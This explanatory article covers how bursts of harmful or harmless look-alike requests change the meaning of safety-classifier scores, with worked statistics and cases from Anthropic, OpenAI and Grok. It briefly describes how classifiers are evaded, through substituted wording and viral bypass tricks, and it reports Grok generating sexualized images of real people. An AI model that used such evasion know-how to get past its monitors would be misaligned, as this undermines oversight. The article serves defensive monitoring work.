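# Sudden surges in harmful requests and the calibration of safety classifiers for language models

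## Safety classifiers, their scores and the rate of harmful requests

A safety classifier, or guard model, reads a request to an AI system, or the system's response, and scores how likely it is to break a safety policy. Companies that offer language models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, run these classifiers alongside the main model because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make it refuse all of them. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores above it. The operator may then block the flagged text, send it to a human reviewer or run a second, more careful check on it.

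Operators set thresholds using past traffic, but traffic can change within hours. A terrorist attack, an election, a product launch or a viral trick for bypassing safeguards can cause a burst, which is a sudden rise in harmful requests or in harmless ones that resemble them. The same score may then correspond to a different probability of harm. The reason depends on where in the system the scores are produced and how rare harmful requests normally are.

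### Where the classifiers sit

Anthropic's first published design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), used an input classifier on the user's request and an output classifier on the model's answer. The output classifier didn't see the request, so an answer that replaced the names of chemicals with innocent words looked harmless to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request and scores it as the model writes. Paid testers who tried to break the safeguards found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as with the earlier design.

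The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic put a filter that needs less compute in front of it. In the 2026 version, this filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier also assesses the exchange, and a weighted average of the two results determines whether the answer is stopped.

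In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the average compute per request for a two-stage classifier as the compute for the first stage plus *f* times the compute for the second, where *f* is the fraction of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. In an early cascade at Anthropic, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so an average exchange used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of the second stage alone. The formula leaves out harmful requests because they are a negligible part of normal traffic, but a burst of them can make that assumption less accurate.

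The two stages need different thresholds. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check, not a refusal, so the operator can set that threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. The risk is that the better second stage never checks harmful requests that the first stage misses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar cascade, in which the first tier is a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The second tier, a model trained to reason about the safety policy, determines which category of threat an answer falls into and blocks the high-risk ones. A flag at the first tier therefore indicates the topic of a conversation, not whether it is harmful. A virology exam at a few large universities could send many more conversations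 to the second tier without any increase in harmful requests. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers on the model's internal activations, which pause the answer partway through while a separate check runs.

Safeguards also apply to whole accounts, because some risks appear only over a long conversation or across several, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out. Trained staff read flagged accounts in context before deciding on a ban. Milder measures include closer monitoring and stricter model settings. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning e-mail, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Developers can attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. Errors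 at this level have serious consequences, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful under the policy in force. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class of request, so neither depends on prevalence. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, does depend on prevalence because it is calculated across both classes.

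A classifier is calibrated if 30% of the requests that it scores 0.3 are harmful, and likewise at every other score. A classifier can rank requests well without being calibrated. Suppose an engineer takes a calibrated classifier and halves both its scores and its threshold. It flags the same requests as before, with the same recall and precision, but each score is now half the true probability of harm. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) names two users who need accurate probabilities, a human expert who decides case by case and an automatic system that weighs the harm of one kind of error against the other.

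Engineers also use "calibrate" more loosely, to mean setting a threshold that produces a chosen flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers by finding the threshold at which a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The flag rate can differ on other text. Two of their systems with thresholds set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. Whether a guard model's scores are calibrated in the strict sense, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harmfulness, must be measured separately.

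### A quiet day

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests on a quiet day, and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.5% of benign ones.

| Illustration: one quiet day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Benign | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 58,950 | 9,941,050 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 divided by 58,950, or 15.3%. More than five flags in six are false, although the classifier catches nine harmful requests in ten and leaves 99.5% of benign ones alone. In general terms:

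precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Precision is low because benign requests far outnumber harmful ones. There are 999 benign requests for each harmful one, and 0.5% of 999 is about five, so the classifier produces about five false flags and an average of 0.9 true flags per harmful request. Better recall barely helps, because a classifier that caught all 10,000 harmful requests would still have a precision of only 16.7%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise precision to 64%.

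None of this would show in a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, where the same classifier would reach a precision of 99.4%. Balanced sets are common in development, but precision measured on them is almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on some 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They compared classifiers only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance at the low end determines whether a classifier is fit for production. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the invented service would have slightly more false flags than true ones.

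The false-positive rate depends on which benign requests one counts. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested the safeguarded GPT-6 Astra on a set of biology requests. OpenAI reports that the model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and let through 95.3% of the benign ones. That is a false-positive rate of 4.7%, more than nine times the invented classifier's rate. But these biology questions were written to test refusals, and the figures include refusals by the model itself. The rate should be far lower on ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with viruses.

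Whether a precision of 15.3% is tolerable depends on what the service does with flagged requests. If it blocks them, it turns away 49,950 harmless requests a day. If it only escalates them to a second stage, that stage has a much easier task, because about one in seven of the requests it receives is harmful, instead of one in a thousand. Suppose, as an illustration, that the second stage confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the benign ones. It then blocks 8,550 harmful requests and 999 benign ones, a precision of about 90%. Overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%.

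### How rare harmful traffic is in production

Few companies publish base rates for harmful requests. The nearest thing from OpenAI concerns signs of distress, which are not violations of policy but pose the same problem of measurement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
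|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Counting users instead of messages changes the figure by a factor of three to seven, so a prevalence is hard to use without its unit. In the suicide row the criteria also differ, since the figure for users counts only explicit signs while the one for messages includes implicit ones. OpenAI calls the estimates provisional and warns that small differences in method can change them substantially. It also compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 suggests psychosis or mania, and at that prevalence the invented classifier would have a precision of 1.8%.

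Anthropic instead publishes refusal rates, for a policy limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, on a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues ran the classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting them act on it (shadow deployment). The first stage, a probe, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, 10 million requests would lead to 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals, so the second stage would clear about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

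Anthropic presents this as a fall of 87% from the first system. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because it sets a share of queries over a month against an increase measured on a small sample of conversations. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the fall from that figure is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but both cost much more to run and testers found serious vulnerabilities in them more often.

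Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If the paper is right, the false-positive rate cannot be noticeably above 0.05%, and the harmful requests that the system caught cannot have exceeded 0.05% of traffic. But the refusal rate would not show whether the 5,000 refusals were nearly all mistakes, nearly all correct or somewhere in between. People would have to read a sample of them to find out.

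Raw counts are even weaker evidence of prevalence. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays Wall Street Journal reporting of hundreds of such users since the summer of 2025. Prevalence can't be calculated from that count without the total numbers of users and requests. The count is consistent with the general picture, in which the most serious requests are a tiny share of traffic and the invented service's 0.1% rate is probably on the high side for a single narrow policy.

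### How traffic can shift

Statisticians classify changes in traffic by what stays fixed. Heiser and colleagues give the standard definitions in terms of a case's features and its label. Here, each case is a request, and its label is harmful or benign.

Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, the proportion of requests that are harmful changes, but the distribution of requests within the harmful and benign classes stays the same. For example, if harmful requests of every kind triple with their wording unchanged, "Write a text message that looks as if it came from a bank and asks for the PIN" arrives three times as often.

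Under covariate shift, the mix of requests changes, but the probability of harm given the request does not. For example, after a news story about an accident at home, thousands of people might ask "Which cleaning products must I never mix?", but the chance that any one of them means harm is as small as before. Prevalence can also change under covariate shift. It falls if the requests that become more common are safer than average and rises if they are riskier.

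Concept shift is a change in the probability that a given request is harmful. On most days, the people who ask "Which entrance do the election staff use on Friday?" are volunteers and reporters. After an online call to intimidate vote counters, the same question is more likely to come from someone who intends to intimidate them. A new policy can also cause concept shift, without any change in the users, by classing a previously allowed request as harmful. (Heiser and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where either the overall mix of requests or the overall share of each label stays the same.) Concept shift is the hardest of the three to correct for, because the relation between request and label has changed in an unknown way.

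The total number of requests, the share that are harmful and the kind of harmful request can each change separately. If the invented service doubles to 20 million requests a day and prevalence stays at 0.1%, the second stage or the reviewers receive 117,900 flags instead of 58,950, but precision is still 15.3%. If the total stays at 10 million while harmful requests rise from 10,000 to 30,000, prevalence triples and a flagged request is more likely to be harmful. The total and prevalence could also stay the same while the harmful requests switch overnight from bank fraud to bomb threats, in wordings that were not in the classifier's training data.

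## What a burst does to the meaning of a score

If every kind of harmful request becomes more common and the wording stays the same, Bayes' rule gives the exact new probability that a request with a given score is harmful. This is label shift, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) illustrates with an outbreak of disease. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have it. A doctor who kept quoting the old probability would understate the risk, and so would a safety classifier that kept giving the same scores during a surge of harmful requests.

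### From old odds to new odds

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a request is harmful divided by the probability that it is benign. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule splits these odds into two factors:

odds of harm given the score = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of harm, before the classifier scores a request, are prevalence divided by one minus prevalence. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of a score among harmful requests divided by its frequency among benign ones. On the invented service's quiet day, the prior odds are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. If a score of 0.30 really means a 30% chance of harm, or odds of 0.30/0.70, the likelihood ratio at that score must be (0.30/0.70) × 999, or about 428.

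Under label shift, harmful requests keep their own distribution and benign requests keep theirs, so the likelihood ratio is still 428 during the burst. Only the prior odds change. Dividing the equation for the burst by the equation for the quiet day removes the likelihood ratio:

new odds of harm = old odds of harm × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) derive the same correction for any number of classes. According to Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, statisticians knew a special case by 1979, and credit-risk analysts use the correction to update the probability that a borrower will default.

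The rule requires two prevalences. The new one is hard to estimate during a burst, but the old one can also cause mistakes. It must be the prevalence in the data used to calibrate the scores, which may not be live traffic. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers often train medical classifiers on more balanced data than the classifiers are later used on, and half the prompts in Cunningham and colleagues' training set were harmful. If a classifier's scores are calibrated for a balanced set, the old prior odds are 1, and a score of 0.30 means a 0.04% chance of harm on the invented service's quiet day. The label shift from the balanced set to that day's traffic is far larger than the shift in most bursts.

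### Burst A: ten times as many harmful requests

Suppose that prevalence on the invented service rises from 0.1% to 1% while the total stays at 10 million requests a day. The prior odds of harm rise from 1:999 to 1:99, a factor of 999/99, or 10.09. Before the rise, a request scored 0.30 had odds of 0.43 of being harmful. Multiplying those odds by 10.09 gives 4.32, which is a probability of 0.81, so a request with the same score is now probably harmful.

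| Illustration: score, calibrated on a quiet day | Probability of harm during burst A |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 35% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.30 | 81% |
| 0.50 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 99% |

Scores in the lower middle of the range change most in meaning. The largest change is at a score of about 0.24, where the probability that a request is harmful rises to 0.76. A request scored 0.90 was already likely to be harmful, so the burst raises that probability only a little.

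On a log-odds scale, the correction adds the same amount, here 2.31, to every score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast classifiers, works through a similar example in which the share of positive cases rises to 35%. The model's predictions stay the same, but positives become more frequent than predicted across the range of scores. The guide calls such a model underconfident.

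Burst A produces 90,000 true flags and 49,500 false ones. Total flags rise from 58,950 to 139,500, and precision rises from 15.3% to 64.5%. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so an operator who watched only recall would notice nothing. An operator who watched only precision would think the system had improved, even though the classifier now misses 10,000 of the 100,000 harmful requests, ten times as many as on the quiet day.

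The prior-odds rule also explains the rise in precision, which is the probability of harm among all requests above the threshold. On the quiet day, the odds of harm in that group are 9,000 to 49,950, or 0.18. Multiplying them by 10.09 gives 1.82, or a precision of 64.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that the rule holds for any such range of scores. The operator therefore only needs to know how often requests in that range were harmful before the burst, even if the classifier doesn't give the exact probability of harm for each request. The same calculation works below the threshold, where the share of harmful requests rises from one in 9,941 to one in 986.

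Errors in the original calibration carry over and can grow. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an upper bound on the error after correction that increases with the ratio between the two classes' weights, which is 10.09 in burst A. Suppose that requests scored 0.02 were actually harmful 3% of the time on the quiet day. During burst A, the rule would correct that score to 17% when the true figure was 24%, so an error of one percentage point would grow to almost seven.

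### Burst B: a million harmless questions

Suppose instead that an accident in the news prompts a million extra questions about dangerous chemicals, all of them benign, while the number of harmful requests stays at 10,000. The questions resemble harmful ones, so the classifier flags 5% of them, ten times its usual rate for benign requests. That adds 50,000 false flags.

| Illustration | Quiet day | Burst A | Burst B |
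|---|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 11,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| All flags | 58,950 | 139,500 | 108,950 |
| False flags | 49,950 | 49,500 | 99,950 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 15.3% | 64.5% | 8.3% |

Both bursts raise the number of flags, but precision rises in one and falls in the other, so an operator can't identify the kind of burst from the number of flags alone. Raising the threshold to relieve the reviewers would mostly spare harmless users in burst B, but in burst A it would let more harmful requests through on the day when they were most numerous.

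The prior-odds rule does not work for burst B. The extra questions lower prevalence slightly, from 0.1% to 0.091%, so the rule would predict a precision of 14.1%, but the actual precision is 8.3%. The rule fails because the distribution of benign requests has also changed, raising the overall false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.91%. A harmful request is now only about 99 times as likely to be flagged as a benign one, down from 180 times.

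*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activations, describes the same problem. It adds that curated test prompts differ substantially from what real users write, so a threshold set on those prompts may not produce the intended false-positive rate even before a burst.

A real event such as an attack could cause both bursts at once, because some people might look for ways to imitate it while many more try to understand what happened. If burst A's 100,000 harmful requests coincided with burst B's million extra questions, the invented classifier would produce 189,500 flags with a precision of 47.5%. An operator who knew the new prevalence exactly and applied the prior-odds rule would expect a precision of 62.3%.

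### When old scores keep their meaning

Under label shift, bursts break the calibration of even the best possible classifier, though other bursts may not. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with simulated data in which two equally common classes shifted until one made up 80% of cases. Their classifier gave the exact probability for every case in the original data. If the scores had stayed calibrated after the shift, about half of the cases scored between 0.4 and 0.6 would have belonged to the larger class, but clearly more than half did. For a score of 0.5, the prior-odds rule gives an 80% probability that a case belongs to that class.

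Covariate shift, by contrast, leaves the probability of harm for any given request unchanged, so a classifier that gives the true probability for each request needs no correction. Tasche calls this shift "rather benign in principle". Suppose an anti-fraud policy forbids writing fake messages from banks, whoever asks for them. If such requests become ten times as common, prevalence rises, but each one still breaks the policy. A request scored 0.30 because its wording is borderline still has a 30% chance of breaking the policy.

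In that case, the prior-odds rule would turn an accurate 0.30 into an inaccurate 0.81. Tasche shows that the new prevalence alone doesn't determine the right correction, because many different adjustments to the scores would produce the same average. An operator who learns that prevalence has risen to 1% therefore can't work out what a score of 0.30 now means without also assuming something about the kind of shift.

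Leaving scores alone during a burst also requires much more than calibration. Heiser and colleagues warn that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal, meaning one that does not give the true probability for every case. A calibrated classifier has to be right only on average among requests with the same score. Suppose that 1,000 requests score 0.30 on a quiet day. Of these, 250 are of a kind that is harmful 90% of the time, and 750 are of a kind that is harmful 10% of the time. In total, 225 + 75 = 300 are harmful, so the score is calibrated. Then a news story makes the safer kind ten times as common. The same score now covers 7,750 requests, of which 975, or 12.6%, are harmful. A classifier that had scored the two kinds 0.90 and 0.10 would still be calibrated.

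In the extreme case, a classifier that gave every request a score of 0.001 on the quiet day, when one request in a thousand is harmful, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Any change in prevalence would make it miscalibrated.

Burst B shows a milder form of the same failure. If the classifier gave the true probability of harm for each request, some of the 50,000 extra questions it flagged would be harmful, but none are. It must have been scoring such questions too high all along, but on a quiet day they were too rare for the error to show up in the averages.

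A classifier can also fall between these extremes. Researchers call a classifier multicalibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies both in traffic overall and within each of many overlapping groups, such as requests about chemistry or requests in Spanish. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes an earlier result by Kim and colleagues showing that such a classifier stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of groups is rich enough, which roughly means that it can represent which requests became more common and by how much. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a newer theorem of this kind and cites studies in which multicalibrated predictors did at least as well as standard methods that reweight the data for the shift, and often better.

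For a safety classifier, the usefulness of the guarantee would depend on which groups were defined. A group for questions about household chemicals would help with a surge of questions after an accident with cleaning products, but the guarantee would do little for a viral prompt in an invented code, because no group would pick out that prompt.

### Which kind of shift fits which event

Flores and colleagues justify the label-shift assumption by the direction of cause and effect. It suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. The same argument applies to a safety policy that depends on the user's intent, because the intent leads to the request. If more people have harmful intent but they write the way such people always have, the result is label shift. A fraud ring that sends its usual requests from thousands of new accounts would fit this assumption reasonably well, provided that other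 kinds of harmful request grew in proportion. If only fraud grew, the distribution of requests within the harmful class would change. The rule might then hold for a fraud classifier but not for one that gives a single score for every kind of harm.

Under other policies, the text alone determines the label, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption. A policy might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, regardless of who wants them. An election might bring many more requests for fake quotations from candidates, but each request would get the same label as it would have the month before. The same assumption fits exams, product launches and news stories that bring many curious people to a service, because the questions become more common without becoming more dangerous.

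A viral trick for bypassing safeguards is harder to categorize. If the new wording clearly breaks the policy, the probability of harm given the text has not changed, so the event is technically covariate shift. But the classifier may never have seen similar wording, so there is no reason to trust its score. It might score the new prompts close to zero, which would lower recall. The prior-odds rule could not fix this, because it assumes that the distribution of text among harmful requests stays the same, and the trick changes that distribution.

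### When intent changes but the text does not

The wording of some requests doesn't show whether they are harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone planning to break into one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in biology and other fields where information has both legitimate and harmful uses.

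Suppose the invented service receives 1,000 such requests on a quiet day, and 20 of them come from attackers. A calibrated classifier scores each one 0.02. Then someone publishes a method for exploiting a common programming error, and the next day 100 of the 1,000 requests come from attackers. The text is the same, so the score is still 0.02, but the probability of harm is now 0.10. This is concept shift, and it breaks the calibration of even a classifier that gave the true probability for every request the day before.

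Label shift also changes the probability that a given text is harmful, but it multiplies the odds for every request by the same factor, which the operator can calculate from the old and new prevalences. In the example, the odds have risen by a factor of 5.4 for one kind of request and stayed the same for everything else. Overall prevalence has risen only from 0.1% to 0.1008%, so a correction based on it would barely change the score.

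*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two problems in systems that answer only when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. In one test, the share of queries outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new shares brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. The researchers also changed the correct outcomes while keeping the distribution of inputs the same, so comparing old and new inputs could not help. New labels restored precision to 0.913 when the severity of the change was 5%, but the system answered roughly half as many queries. At 10% severity, it abstained on every query.

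These experiments measured whether a system's accepted answers were correct, so the figures don't apply directly to a safety classifier. Classifiers also face the problem of missing information, and it may be worse when intent is hidden. In the experiments, new labels showed what had changed. But a human reviewer who sees only "find vulnerabilities in my code" has no more information about the user's purpose than the classifier has, and would need something beyond the text, such as the account's history, to judge it. OpenAI's response for cybersecurity was to base access partly on identity and trust.

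Another response is to change what counts as harmful. Yuan and colleagues trained models to judge whether an answer would be unsafe, with less weight on guessing the user's intent. Under their policy, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. If an operator labeled exchanges by the same standard, a change in users' hidden motives would not change the labels, and the classifier's scores could remain calibrated to the policy. But the scores would not reflect all of the change in risk, because the expected damage rises when more of the people receiving a permitted answer mean to misuse it.

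The operator gets no notice when the intent behind requests changes. If the concept shift comes from a new policy instead, the operator knows when it happened and which requests it affects, and reviewers can label old examples under the new rule.

### Why ranking can survive when calibration fails

The usual measure of how well a classifier ranks requests is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. Tasche shows that AUC doesn't change under label shift. We can see why in burst A, where the request with the higher score is still more likely to be harmful, although scores of 0.30 and 0.50 come to mean an 81% and a 91% chance of harm. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores can therefore work through the queue in the same order as before. But a system that treats the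 scores as probabilities, for example by sending a person every request with at least a 50% chance of harm, would miss many that now qualify.

Medicine provides a large example. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* (Williamson, Tazare and colleagues, 2022) used the records of almost 12 million adults in England, 7,999 of whom died of COVID-19 during the study's 100 days. The researchers built some models with estimates of how widely the virus was circulating and others without, then tested them in periods with more and less infection. All the models ranked people well, with C-statistics (a measure closely related to AUC) between 0.92 and 0.94. But the models without infection estimates gave substantially wrong probabilities of death. Including an estimate could improve the probabilities, although the results depended on which one the researchers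 used.

A hospital study shows the effect of an outcome becoming rarer. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* applied an existing model to 2,892 new COVID-19 admissions at the six hospitals where researchers had first validated it. Most measures of performance declined only modestly. The main exception was precision, probably because fewer patients were now dying or needing mechanical ventilation. The model still ranked patients well in most groups but did worse among younger ones, so a model with good overall performance can work less well for a particular group.

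*CorrectGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in a setting closer to safety classifiers. It tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct, using 13 datasets held out from training. The models ranked decisions well for every guardrail, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Even the best combination had an average gap of 0.206 between its confidence and the observed frequency of correct decisions. These models assess a guardrail's decisions rather than the requests, and the datasets differ in more than prevalence, so the result can't show how far a label shift alone would move a guard model's scores.

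The problem doesn't show up in AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Flores and colleagues explain that AUC measures how well a classifier would perform if its scores were ideally calibrated. In burst A, the invented classifier would have the same AUC as on the quiet day, even though a request scored 0.30 would now have a 0.81 probability of being harmful.

Other kinds of burst can make the ranking worse. In burst B, the extra benign questions tend to score higher than ordinary benign requests, so more of them outrank harmful ones and AUC falls. The operator can therefore use AUC as a partial test for pure label shift. If AUC in a labeled sample from the burst differs from its quiet-day value by more than chance would explain, the event is not pure label shift, and the prior-odds rule alone will give wrong probabilities. An unchanged AUC is weaker evidence that the event is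 pure label shift, because other kinds of shift can also leave AUC unchanged.

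## Recorded bursts and how far they can be predicted

Few companies have published enough about a surge in requests to show whether it resembled burst A, a rise in harmful requests, or burst B, a rise in harmless requests that look similar. Usable numbers exist for two AI systems. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, sent it a huge number of requests to undress people in photographs. Before the US election of November 2024, users of Claude asked it about politics, mostly for harmless reasons. For terrorist attacks, the best evidence comes from social media, where researchers have followed public posts for years.

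### Grok at New Year 2026

xAI launched its image generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. The trouble grew in late December, Fortune (2026) reports, when Grok apparently began to grant many requests to alter pictures that other people had posted. According to the German broadcaster DW, complaints poured in after X users got an "edit image" button. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's public account between that day and 8 January. The account had posted 311,762 in the nine days before, so its output rose about 14-fold.

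Because the account answers in public, outsiders could collect the images and classify them. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini model to classify another 20,000. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, counted images for 24 hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports her figure. The Guardian (2026) reported on requests instead of images.

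| Source | Period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of sample |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% of sample, about 3 million in all |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
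| The Guardian | 2 January | Requests | 199,612, the peak |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images. That is close to the Times's minimum of 41%, although the periods and definitions differ. The CCDH's share is higher partly because it includes men and children.

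The CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample of 20,000 and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images, for an estimate of 3,002,712. Sampling error on that estimate is only about 30,000 images either way, but it is proportionally larger for rare categories. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

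The definition causes more uncertainty than the sampling. The CCDH counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Under this definition, a picture someone requested of herself in swimwear on a beach counts, although it may harm nobody. None of the shares can therefore serve as the prevalence of harmful requests when calibrating a safety classifier.

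Requests are also a different unit from images. The Guardian's peak of 199,612 requests is less than half the Times's average of roughly 490,000 images a day, so the Guardian's figure presumably covers only some kinds of request. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and estimated that at least a quarter of them asked for an image. A summary page, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), calls all 50,000 "requests made by users", which a reader could easily mistake for requests for images.

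Oh's figure changed more as it spread. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported it as 6,700 images in 24 hours, but the original was 6,700 an hour. The Times's estimate works out at about 8,300 sexualized images of women an hour, which supports the original. TechSpot dates Oh's 24-hour analysis to 5 and 6 January. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images overall were sexualized, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's text. If that share applied to the same 24 hours, her total would be about 7,900 images an hour, compared with an average of about 20,000 in the Times's count. The two counts probably covered different parts of Grok's output.

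*Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, analyzed 1,625 requests for abusive images. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of that group were sexualized. The analysts collected only abusive requests, so their data can't be used to estimate what share of traffic was harmful. Bouchaud's analysis of the prompts found that "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common words. One kind of harmful request had multiplied much faster than others, so the event was not a pure label shift.

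AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire then fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X had limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics infers that X had put some safeguards in place. Conger and colleagues found that after the change Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Ignored requests produce no images, so harmful requests may have fallen much less than the images did, and a classifier that screens requests must still score the ignored ones.

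X's announcement also changed what counted as a violation. On 6 January, according to Fortune, users could still get results with "put her in a transparent bikini". About a week later, X's rules for the account prohibited such images. This was a concept shift for any classifier whose labels predated the change.

### An election on the calendar

Elections are easier to plan for. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of all use of Claude and rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Anthropic used Clio, its tool for grouping conversations by topic, to look at the week of the election. In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyze political systems, policies, current events or data such as voting patterns. In others, they asked for educational material or translations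 of election information. A small proportion broke Anthropic's policy, mainly through political campaigning.

This is the closest published case to burst B, though a mild one. Suppose that election questions on the invented service rose from 50,000 to 100,000 a day and that the classifier flagged 5% of the extra ones, as in burst B. Reviewers would get 2,500 more flags on top of the usual 58,950, an increase of about 4%. A classifier that handled only election policy would be affected more, because the traffic relevant to it would double.

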